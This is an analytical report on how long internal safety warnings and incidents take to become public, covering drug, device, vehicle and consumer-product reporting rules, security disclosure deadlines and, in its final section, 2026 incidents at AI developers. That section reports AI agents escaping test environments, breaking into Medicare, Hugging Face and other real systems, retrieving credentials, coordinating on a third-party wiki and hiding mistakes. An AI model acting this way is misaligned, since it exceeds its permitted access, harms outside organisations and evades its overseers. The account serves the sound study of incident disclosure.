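The two-thirds figure does not apply to safety warnings. Auditors check a company's accounts every year, while nobody routinely checks its files for ignored dangers, so a larger share of warnings than of frauds might stay hidden. But a dangerous product injures people, which attracts attention that false accounts may not. If even a few warnings never become public, there is no true mean lag to estimate. Reporting the share that is public after five, 10 or 20 years would make more sense.

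### Cases chosen because they ended in harm

The five cases are famous because people died or a scandal followed, and this biases the figures in the opposite direction. When an engineer's memo leads to a redesign the following week, no journalist or court has any reason to open the file.

Even among ignored warnings, the long delays are over-represented. Suppose each hidden danger has the same small chance every year of causing a disaster that leads to an inquiry. A warning that stays hidden for 20 years is then about ten times as likely to become a famous case as one that stays hidden for two. Each lag therefore counts in proportion to its length, and the average over famous cases is the mean of the squared lags divided by the mean lag. For exponential lags, this is

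2μ² / μ = 2μ

so a true mean of 10 years would look like 20. Truncation made the same true mean look like 4.2. The two biases need not cancel, since truncation mostly affects recent warnings and nobody knows how strong either is in the five cases.

Warnings that proved wrong also rarely become famous. For a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others turned out to be real risks, unresolved questions or alarms that had led to no regulation.

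Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of mistaken regulations, but it provides little evidence of how often insiders are wrong, because it includes only cases in which a regulator had acted and later evidence made it at least 67 percent likely that the danger was not real. An engineer's mistaken memo that a manager sensibly ignored would not appear on their list or any other.

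### Hindsight

Knowing how a case ended also affects which documents look like warnings. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on the effect of knowing an outcome. In the first, students read a short account of an event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others were also told that one of the four outcomes had happened. For most of the second group, this was false.

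In all 24 comparisons, the students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the probability given to a British victory rose from 34 to 57 percent. Students also differed in how important they considered the account's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", rating it 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

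In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The effect shrank only to 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. People therefore mostly fail when they try to set aside what they know.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online list of repeated studies, records one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The bias may be smaller or less reliable than the original experiments suggested. It is still a particular problem for the "clearest" warnings in the table above, because the person choosing them already knows what went wrong.

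Fischhoff took the idea partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages before the attack of December 1941, and critics later asked how commanders could have missed so many warnings. Wohlstetter answered that the signals (messages that pointed to the attack) had arrived among much noise (messages that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere). "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes.

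Something similar happens whenever investigators open a company's files. Valukas's team reviewed more than 41 million documents about the Cobalt, but they knew to look for an ignition switch, and the staff in 2002 did not. To judge how easily the staff could have noticed the danger, we would need to know how many other faults they reported that year and how many looked just as serious.

Wohlstetter's argument can explain why people fail to recognise a danger, or why a warning stalls before it reaches the people in charge, but it is a poor excuse for delay once someone in charge has understood the danger. The tobacco lawyers picked out the damaging papers very accurately, because they needed to know which ones to keep from juries.

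### What a proper dataset would need

A researcher would have to start with warnings instead of scandals. Ideally, several organisations would let an outside researcher draw a random sample of all the safety concerns their staff wrote down in a given year, including those that managers resolved at once and those that proved wrong. The researcher would then follow every concern in the sample, whether or not it became public.

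Following the hidden warnings would remove most of the truncation problem. Take 100 warnings written 10 years ago, of which 63 have surfaced after an average of 4.2 years. If the researcher also knows that the other 37 exist and are still secret, the mean lag of an exponential distribution is the total time waited divided by the number that surfaced:

(63 × 4.2 + 37 × 10) / 63 = about 10 years

This recovers the true mean, which the 63 public cases could not have revealed on their own.

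*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* names two biases besides truncation. One is censoring, which means knowing that something happened but not exactly when. "1998 at the latest" in the tobacco case is an example, and it is better to record such a date as a range than to pick a day. The other arises when the number of cases is growing. If staff write more warnings every year, recent warnings will dominate the sample, and any of these that have already surfaced will necessarily have short lags.

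To limit hindsight bias, the people who decide which documents count as warnings should not know what happened afterwards. They would also need to see routine fault reports from the same period, mixed in with the other documents. The researcher should define a warning before opening the files, because the choice of start date changed the measured Challenger delay by a factor of 15.

Companies have little reason to agree to any of this, because a list of unresolved dangers would help anyone suing them. They have shared some internal data before, such as the hotline reports that Stubben and Welch studied, but hotlines miss most of the memos and emails that mattered in the five cases. Researchers could also look for events like Andersen's collapse, which expose some companies' files for reasons unrelated to what is in them. For example, when a company goes bankrupt or a rival buys it, outsiders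 may read papers that its managers would never have released. Comparing these companies with similar ones whose files stayed closed could give a first estimate of how many warnings never become public.

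## Whether reporting deadlines shorten the delay

In the United States, makers of medicines, medical devices, vehicles and consumer products must report certain dangers to a regulator within a fixed time. These deadlines are meant to shorten the notification delay, which made up most of the disclosure lag at the tobacco companies and for some of the warnings at Boeing. Device makers usually meet their deadline but sometimes miss it by many months, and nobody knows how quickly they would report without one. The best evidence that a deadline makes companies act faster comes from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw publishes it when the deadline passes.

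### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline needs a trigger, a time limit, a recipient and a penalty for lateness. Newer laws for AI developers have the same four parts. The trigger matters most, because a five-day limit does little to shorten the delay if it only begins ten years late.

| Product | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company learns of a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention | 15 calendar days | FDA |
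| Medical devices | Any employee learns that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could | 30 calendar days | FDA |
| Consumer products | The company has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous | 24 hours | CPSC |
| Vehicles | The maker or the regulator determines that a defect affects safety | 5 working days | NHTSA |

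Limits for the same kind of product can also vary between countries. A manufacturer has 10 days to report a death involving a medical device in the European Union and 30 days in the United States. The American limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health (*21 CFR § 803.53*). Limits for drugs vary less. Bernaus and Bournissen (2026), in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, compared five regulators and found that all of them allow 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction to a drug on the market.

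Most drug and device reports describe what happened to one patient, so they would not have revealed the excess deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, which a statistician found only by comparing the two groups.

The consumer product rule goes furthest in defining when a company knows something. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, a company is considered to know anything known to an employee able to appreciate its significance, and anything it would have found out with reasonable care. The information should ordinarily reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within five working days. Any investigation should take no more than ten working days, and the company must then report within 24 hours. The total is about 16 working days, or a little over three weeks. The company may deny in its report that the product is defective, so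 it can report early without admitting a defect.

Vehicle makers have more control over when their deadline starts to run. They have five working days to report a defect after it "has been determined to be safety related" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*). The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days, according to a letter from the regulator (Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*). Ten more days would have made little difference for the Chevrolet Cobalt. On 31 January 2014 a General Motors committee decided to recall the car, and the company told NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later. But the supplier had measured the weak switch 12 years earlier. NHTSA did not accept the committee's decision as the starting point, and fined the company $35 million, the most the law then allowed.

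The maximum fine for reporting a dangerous consumer product late is lower. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set it at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series from January 2022, with the next revision due by 1 December 2026. Each product sold can count as a separate violation, so a company can reach the overall maximum after selling 143 products. Further delay then doesn't increase the fine, although it may increase the damages injured customers can claim.

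Some penalties have come close to the maximum. Johnson Health Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million over treadmills that injured more than 70 people, according to a document from Senator Welch's office that argues for heavier fines (*CAP Act One Pager*, 2026). The CPSC has imposed penalties above $15 million at least five times since 2023 (Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance*). But the agency's legal position is uncertain. Its members voted to hand nearly all their powers to the chairman before it lost its quorum in 2025, and by April 2026 no court had ruled on whether they could do that (Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements*, 2026).

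### How often device makers are late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that 3,028 device makers sent the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The study compared the date each maker said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time taken to report | Number of reports | Share |
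|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 13.5 percent of the reports were definitely late, and two thirds of those arrived after more than six months. Slow paperwork alone probably doesn't explain this, because most late reports would then have arrived soon after the thirtieth day.

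Because some reports have no dates, the share that were late could be anywhere from 13.5 percent, if every undated report was on time, to 29 percent, if every one was late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, which is correct only if all the undated reports were late. Leaving out the undated reports gives 16 percent, but that assumes they were late as often as the rest. A maker that knows it is late has a reason to leave the date blank, though some of the errors look like carelessness, such as dates implying that the FDA heard about the event before the maker did.

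Even the valid dates come from the makers, who could record a later date than the true one. The 13.5 percent is therefore a minimum only if the makers were honest about when they learned of each event.

Device makers were late with 7 percent of reports about deaths and 14 percent of those about malfunctions, so they may have prioritized the worst outcomes. But they were late more often with high-risk devices (22.4 percent of dated reports) than with low-risk ones (6.9 percent). Paul Ma and colleagues found in 2015 that drug companies had missed the 15-day limit for about 10 percent of serious and unexpected reactions.

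Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent) together sent more than half of the late device reports. Late reports often came in large batches (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). One glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of the late reports, and all of its late reports arrived in the month the company recalled it. The recall may have prompted staff to review old files, or the company may have held the reports until withholding them no longer protected the product.

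Becton Dickinson said its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020 (AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025)). If so, the company had the evidence but had not recognised it, and the review was an improvement even though it produced thousands of late reports. A regulator that punished every late report equally would discourage such reviews.

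The study shows how often makers miss the deadline, but not how much the deadline shortens the delay, because every maker was subject to it. Without it, the 71 percent might have reported just as quickly or might never have reported.

### Companies fined for reporting late

*Hazardous Waits* (Gosselar and Lincoln, 2008), a Public Citizen report on consumer products, examined 46 cases since 2002 in which the CPSC had fined a company for late reporting. The companies took an average of 993 days to tell the agency after learning of a defect, and the agency took another 209 days to tell the public, a total of about three years and four months.

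The 993-day average shows how badly a deadline can fail, since it is about 45 times the three weeks or so that the rule allows. It can't be used to estimate the delay at a typical company, because the CPSC published details only of the cases that ended in a fine.

The 209 days are more informative because the CPSC did not select the cases based on how slowly it had acted. The cases could still be unusual if companies that report late also argue longer about a recall. In one case, the agency took longer than the company. By February 2000, Polaris had received 1,147 reports of faulty oil lines on an all-terrain vehicle, including 42 fires and 18 burned riders. It told the CPSC a year later, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Consumer Protection Officials Delay Months to Notify Public* (2008). The agency warned the public in April 2003, more than two years after Polaris told it.

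Public Citizen blames the delay between a company's report and the public warning on the law that lets companies sue to stop the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from naming them. The CPSC also has to negotiate each recall, which takes time even with a willing company. A deadline that binds only the company cannot shorten this delay, whatever its cause.

Congress raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million soon after the study appeared, but long delays continued. Between 2013 and 2022, the bicycle-parts maker Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about cranksets that came apart, and dozens of complaints from seriously hurt riders. *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026) reports that Shimano agreed in March 2026 to pay $11.5 million for failing to report the danger immediately.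 One case cannot show whether larger fines made other companies report sooner.

### When the finder publishes

Software companies face a different kind of deadline. Outside researchers often find security flaws in their products, and many follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately and allows it a fixed time to repair the flaw, usually 90 days. When the time is up, the researcher publishes the flaw whether or not the company has repaired it.

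When an outside researcher reports a security flaw to a company, the deadline for publication is counted from the day of the report, so the company cannot delay its start. The company also cannot keep the flaw secret by doing nothing, because the researcher already knows about it. Publication penalizes the company because attackers can then use the flaw against its customers.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, found that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1 percent chance each day of repairing a given flaw, it would take 69 days to repair half of its flaws. At 2.5 percent a day, it would take about 27 days. Some of the difference may be because researchers published the flaws that most needed attention,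 but the effect is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021, of which companies had repaired 351. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Only one repair in 2021 took longer than the deadline plus the 14 extra days that the team allows when a repair is almost ready.

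The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why repairs became faster. Companies may have learned to take it seriously or become better at releasing updates. The companies that Project Zero studies are large and well staffed, and smaller ones might not make repairs as quickly.

A rigid deadline can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In January 2015 Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix, and Microsoft complained that customers would suffer. Google introduced the 14-day extension the following month. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for 30 days after a timely fix, to give customers time to install it. Since July 2025 Project Zero has publicly announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. It doesn't describe the flaw in these announcements,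 so attackers learn little they can use.

A publication deadline is harder to apply to an internal warning, because usually nobody outside the organisation has a copy. If Roger Boisjoly's memo on the O-rings had gone to an independent body with the right to publish it after 90 days, the public could have seen it by the end of October 1985, three months before Challenger's launch. But an insider who expected publication might have hesitated to write such a memo.

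### Postponing the moment of knowledge

A company can meet any reporting deadline if it decides for itself when it became aware of a defect. General Motors made that easier by discouraging words that might have started the reporting period. A 2008 company presentation advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports and to write "does not perform to design" instead. NHTSA objected to the presentation when it fined the company in 2014.

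Definitions like those in the consumer product rule are meant to prevent this. The device rule, *21 CFR Part 803*, is also strict, and its 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of a reportable event. Shimano changed the design or manufacture of its cranksets nine times during the years when customers were complaining. The CPSC lists safety-related design changes among the information a company should examine when deciding whether to report, so a series of redesigns can help show when the company knew of a problem.

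But a regulator can usually apply such definitions only years later, after it has obtained the company's files. The definitions make it easier to punish a late report but do not reveal a hidden danger at the time. A company that expects a strict definition may also tell its staff to write less down.

A duty to hand over raw data on a fixed schedule is harder to postpone. Since 2003, vehicle makers have had to send NHTSA regular counts of deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, whether or not they think a defect exists. This leaves the regulator to identify defects from the data, and it may miss them.

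### Too many reports to read

NHTSA failed in the case of the Cobalt. In 2007 and again in 2010, its staff looked at reports of airbags that had not inflated, but each time the agency decided not to open a formal investigation. It had evidence of the danger years before General Motors admitted the defect, but did not recognise the pattern.

The FDA has even more to read. The reports in Everhart and colleagues' study arrived at about 3,600 a day. Almost two thirds concerned malfunctions that had hurt nobody, and only about 11 a day concerned deaths. A small team could read 11 reports a day closely, but the agency needs software and analysts to find a pattern in 3,600. According to AHCJ, the government laid off about 180 employees from the FDA's device centre in February 2025, though it later reinstated some.

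Stricter deadlines would probably increase the number of reports, since a company that fears a fine will report anything doubtful. The CPSC already advises companies, "when in doubt, report", and says that many reports require no corrective action (CPSC). The extra reports are worth having if staff can dismiss a false alarm in an hour and a missed danger can kill, but not if staff fall so far behind that they read the serious reports late as well.

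Setting different deadlines for different dangers helps, as with the FDA's five-day and 30-day limits. Using information that companies do not control also helps. In an editorial published with the device study, other researchers recommend searching records of routine medical care for signs of harm instead of waiting for manufacturers to report it. That would also catch dangers the manufacturers had missed.

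### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company that has to publish whatever it learns might prefer not to learn it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this objection mathematically in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each company starts without knowing how dangerous its product is. It can pay to find out, and can choose to prove the result to buyers. As in Ronald Dye's model, buyers cannot tell whether a silent company has a bad result or none. At first, Polinsky and Shavell assume that companies do not have to compensate anyone who is hurt.

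Suppose half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A company earns $25 million if buyers know its product is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they think the two are equally likely. These amounts follow from the simplest version of the model, in which greater danger lowers both the price and the number of buyers.

If companies must publish their results, a company that tests can expect to earn

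(25 + 1) / 2 = $13 million

before paying for the test. A company that does not test earns $9 million, because buyers know that its silence means only that it has no result. Testing is therefore worth $4 million to the company, and it will not pay more than that for a test.

If companies may keep bad results secret, silence looks worse. Suppose half of them test. Those with good results publish, so the silent group consists of the untested half and the quarter that found a danger. Two thirds of the silent products are then dangerous, and a silent company earns only about $5.4 million. A company that tests can expect

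(25 + 5.4) / 2 = $15.2 million

which is $9.8 million more than it would earn without testing. Secrecy more than doubles the value of a test, because the company can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. Any company whose test would cost between $4 million and $9.8 million will test only if it does not have to publish the result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything that companies know, but companies know less than they would under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for which effect is larger. Their result implies that disclosure rules can backfire, but it gives no reason to expect that they usually do.

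The extra testing that companies do when they can keep the results secret helps only because more of them discover that their products are safe and tell buyers so. In the example, a quarter of all companies know that they are selling something dangerous, and none of them discloses it. In this model, compulsory disclosure brings more internal warnings into the open, even though companies run fewer tests.

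The objection would be stronger if the model allowed for repairs. A company that finds a danger through testing may repair the product without telling anyone, but in the model the danger is set before the test and doesn't change afterward. When a product is easy to repair, skipping a test could lead to deaths that no disclosure rule would prevent.

The conclusion also depends on liability. It still holds if companies pay only when they have been careless, because in the model they take enough care to avoid paying. If they had to compensate every injured customer in full, buyers would have no reason to care about the danger, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect. But nobody can fully compensate a person who has died, and the tobacco companies paid smokers nothing for decades. In the related model of *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the choice between compulsory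 disclosure and lawsuits also depends on how much of the harm a company has to pay for.

Most reporting deadlines are milder than the rule in the model. A report to the CPSC is confidential at first, so it does not immediately drive buyers away, although it may lead to a recall. This confidentiality lengthens the publication delay, but it may also make companies less afraid to test.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the objection would largely disappear if regulators could decide what companies must test. Regulators come closest to this with medicines, which need trials before they go on sale, though Merck could still decline to run a trial of Vioxx's effect on the heart. They require much less testing of ordinary products. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last.

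## How long warnings and incidents at AI developers have taken to come out

When AI models began getting into other people's computer systems without permission in 2026, no American law required OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The incidents with usable dates still became public within about three months of the developer noticing them, much faster than most of the warnings in the five older cases. In most of these incidents, the developer took longer to notice what had happened than the incident then took to become public. Few warnings by staff have dates, and those that do took longer to come out.

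The disclosure lag for an incident starts when someone at the company first records what the model did. Recognition delay is the time between the incident and that record.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them answer research questions from public sources. In June 2026 it asked an experimental model how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was working as an agent, so it could visit websites and take other actions without a person approving each one, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figure, it got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it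 had not authorised this and had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time. Some news reports date the access to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States.

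| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | none (first evidence) |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | recognition, up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | escalation and notification, at least 29 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | publication, 14 days |

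The public heard of the breach 97 days after it happened, and the disclosure lag was at least 43 days. If OpenAI's staff wrote their record before 12 August, the 54-day period would be shorter and the 29-day period longer by the same amount, but the total would still be 97 days.

It is hard to tell how much of the 29 days went to escalation and how much to notification. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident. Either the news had still not reached Altman at least 20 days after the security team recorded it, or he knew and passed up an easy chance to tell the government.

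OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. On 10 September, it sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have discovered this between the two dates. If so, its investigation was still unfinished when it sent the email, and wanting to finish it was a poor reason to wait until then.

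Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI did not contest this for long, and apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company again conceded that it had handled the matter badly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

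The government also responded slowly. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September.

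Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials met OpenAI that day. Albanese made his announcement two days later. An earlier meeting could therefore have shortened the 14-day wait by perhaps a week or more. Some of the wait was useful, because an announcement before staff had repaired the weakness would have invited other intruders. The messages also show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before the government was ready to.

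OpenAI's models also gained unwanted access to three other Australian agencies in the same period. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September. OpenAI said the activity at the institute had not met its threshold for disclosure because the data seemed to be public.

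It is unclear whether the Medicare case was a hack. Bot Mutiny reports that the security news site The Record found signs that the portal may simply have let anonymous visitors in. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also thought the question was unsettled. OpenAI later admitted that the model retrieved credentials and internal files, which makes it less likely that the access was innocent. The question matters little for measuring the delay, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the access as an incident by August.

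### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI found the Australian activity only because it was searching old records of its agents' work, a search it began after a worse breach in July at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Tom's Hardware dates that intrusion to the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

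OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, recounts that on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, still unaware that its own models were responsible. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI's staff then understood that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced it the next day.

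The disclosure lag was therefore one day, after a recognition delay of more than a week. The recognition delay looks longer if earlier signs are included. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. In its technical report of 26 August, the company attributed this partly to hindsight. That excuse is less convincing for a model leaving an environment meant to contain it than for the O-rings or the ignition switch, where hindsight made weak signals look strong.

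In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published all three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July, about a week after it began looking. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions themselves, according to CyberScoop.

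The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across an unexamined set that contained it. The evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months by then. Anthropic disclosed the incident between 9 and 39 days later, on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

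Late detection is the best-supported explanation for these delays, and the volume of records makes it plausible. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records, and software flagged 9.2 million of them for review. One person reading a flagged record every minute would need more than 70 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents, though a sceptic can fairly object that Anthropic was relying on its own model to report on its own model.

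Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, accepted part of this criticism, telling them that the models had improved faster than the company expected and that its security controls had been insufficient.

The Hugging Face breach prompted the searches at both companies, and as a result most of the other incidents became public within the next 12 weeks. How long an incident from early 2026 stayed hidden therefore depended largely on how long before July it had happened. Boeing's files came out in a similar way after the two 737 MAX crashes.

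### Misbehaviour without a category

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach within a day of understanding it, but it never announced what its agents had done to a German wiki for software developers. From 24 May 2026, the agents added about 17,000 posts to the wiki, which had been almost dormant for a decade, to coordinate with one another and share answers to their assigned tasks. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts.

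SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors who browsed as a person would first appeared on the wiki from OpenAI's network on 21 June. The posts stopped the next day. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later.

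The disclosure lag was 75 days if the visitors on 21 June understood what they were looking at, which a network address cannot show. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI knew weeks before the researchers published, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. By that account, the lag would be shorter but still weeks long. The date on which OpenAI told a regulator is also unknown. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when.

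OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question". Researchers handled it and wrote it up in the documents that accompany new models, while security breaches went to a team whose procedures included telling the public. The agents' behaviour on the wiki looked to the researchers like another example of behaviour they had already described.

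This is believable, and it resembles Marshall's failure to classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways inside the company and already had a category for it. But they should have been able to see, without a new category, that this case was different because the wiki belonged to someone else and its moderator had to clean up.

The explanation also fits badly with an account from Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York. Ryan wrote that over the summer, after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki by then, it had no reason after that question to doubt that outsiders would want to hear about it. This account gives only Ryan's side of the exchange.

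On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, in which models had hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet or communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. The oldest dated from the previous October, so it took about 11 months to come out. We can't tell how much of that was disclosure lag without knowing when someone at OpenAI first recognised the case. Chen said the industry had no agreed standard for such disclosures, and OpenAI has since set a timetable for its own.

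Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups a similar batch of incidents at the company into four kinds, including working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

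A developer has a reasonable case for not publicly announcing every small fault, because too many reports can hide the serious ones, as at the FDA. Notifying only the organisation affected avoids that problem. The developer is also poorly placed to judge which faults are minor, because it does not see how much work a wrongly submitted form makes for the agency that receives it.

### Other companies and lawyers

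Outside companies complicate disclosure further, as in the case of Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities. In some of its tests, models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened in May to models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that Irregular told the developers in late July. The four companies made it public separately over the next seven weeks. Google was last, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems.

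Anthropic gives a somewhat different account. It says it found the incidents in its own records and then notified its testing partner, and the dates it gives start in January. Its discovery may have led Irregular to contact the other developers.

The Irregular tests allow a better comparison than any other set of AI incidents. The developers had the same supplier and the same fault, and heard of it at about the same time, so late detection cannot explain Google's lag of at least seven weeks after it was told. The need to warn victims first cannot explain it either, because Google and Anthropic each had three organisations to warn, and Anthropic warned its three within days in July. Google may have had other reasons, such as requests from the affected companies. But the difference between developers suggests that the lag depended a good deal on their own choices.

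Publishing separately also misled the public. Constantin points out that four models escaping from four developers looks like evidence of how capable models have become, when the actual problem was one badly configured test and how developers manage a supplier. Irregular knew of the common cause before the public did, but a testing firm has little reason to announce its clients' failures before the clients do.

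Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported that an agent had behaved in unsanctioned ways during the institute's own cyber testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The report was public by 9 September, when Anthropic linked to it and said it planned its own assessment of the records. A public body has no paying clients to protect, which may make it more willing to publish than a firm like Irregular.

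Affected organisations sometimes ask for confidentiality. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report at their request, and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to omit a name or a technical detail, but weaker reasons to delay the whole account, since Anthropic was able to publish without the names.

There is little evidence that lawyers delayed disclosure here, though they kept the tobacco companies' files closed and restricted research at Meta. OpenAI told Gizmodo that claims its legal team had discouraged investigation of the wiki were false, but it acknowledges that legal and security obligations can delay the publication of details. Outsiders cannot tell how much time legal review added without knowing when lawyers received and returned a draft.

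| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public | From event to public | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
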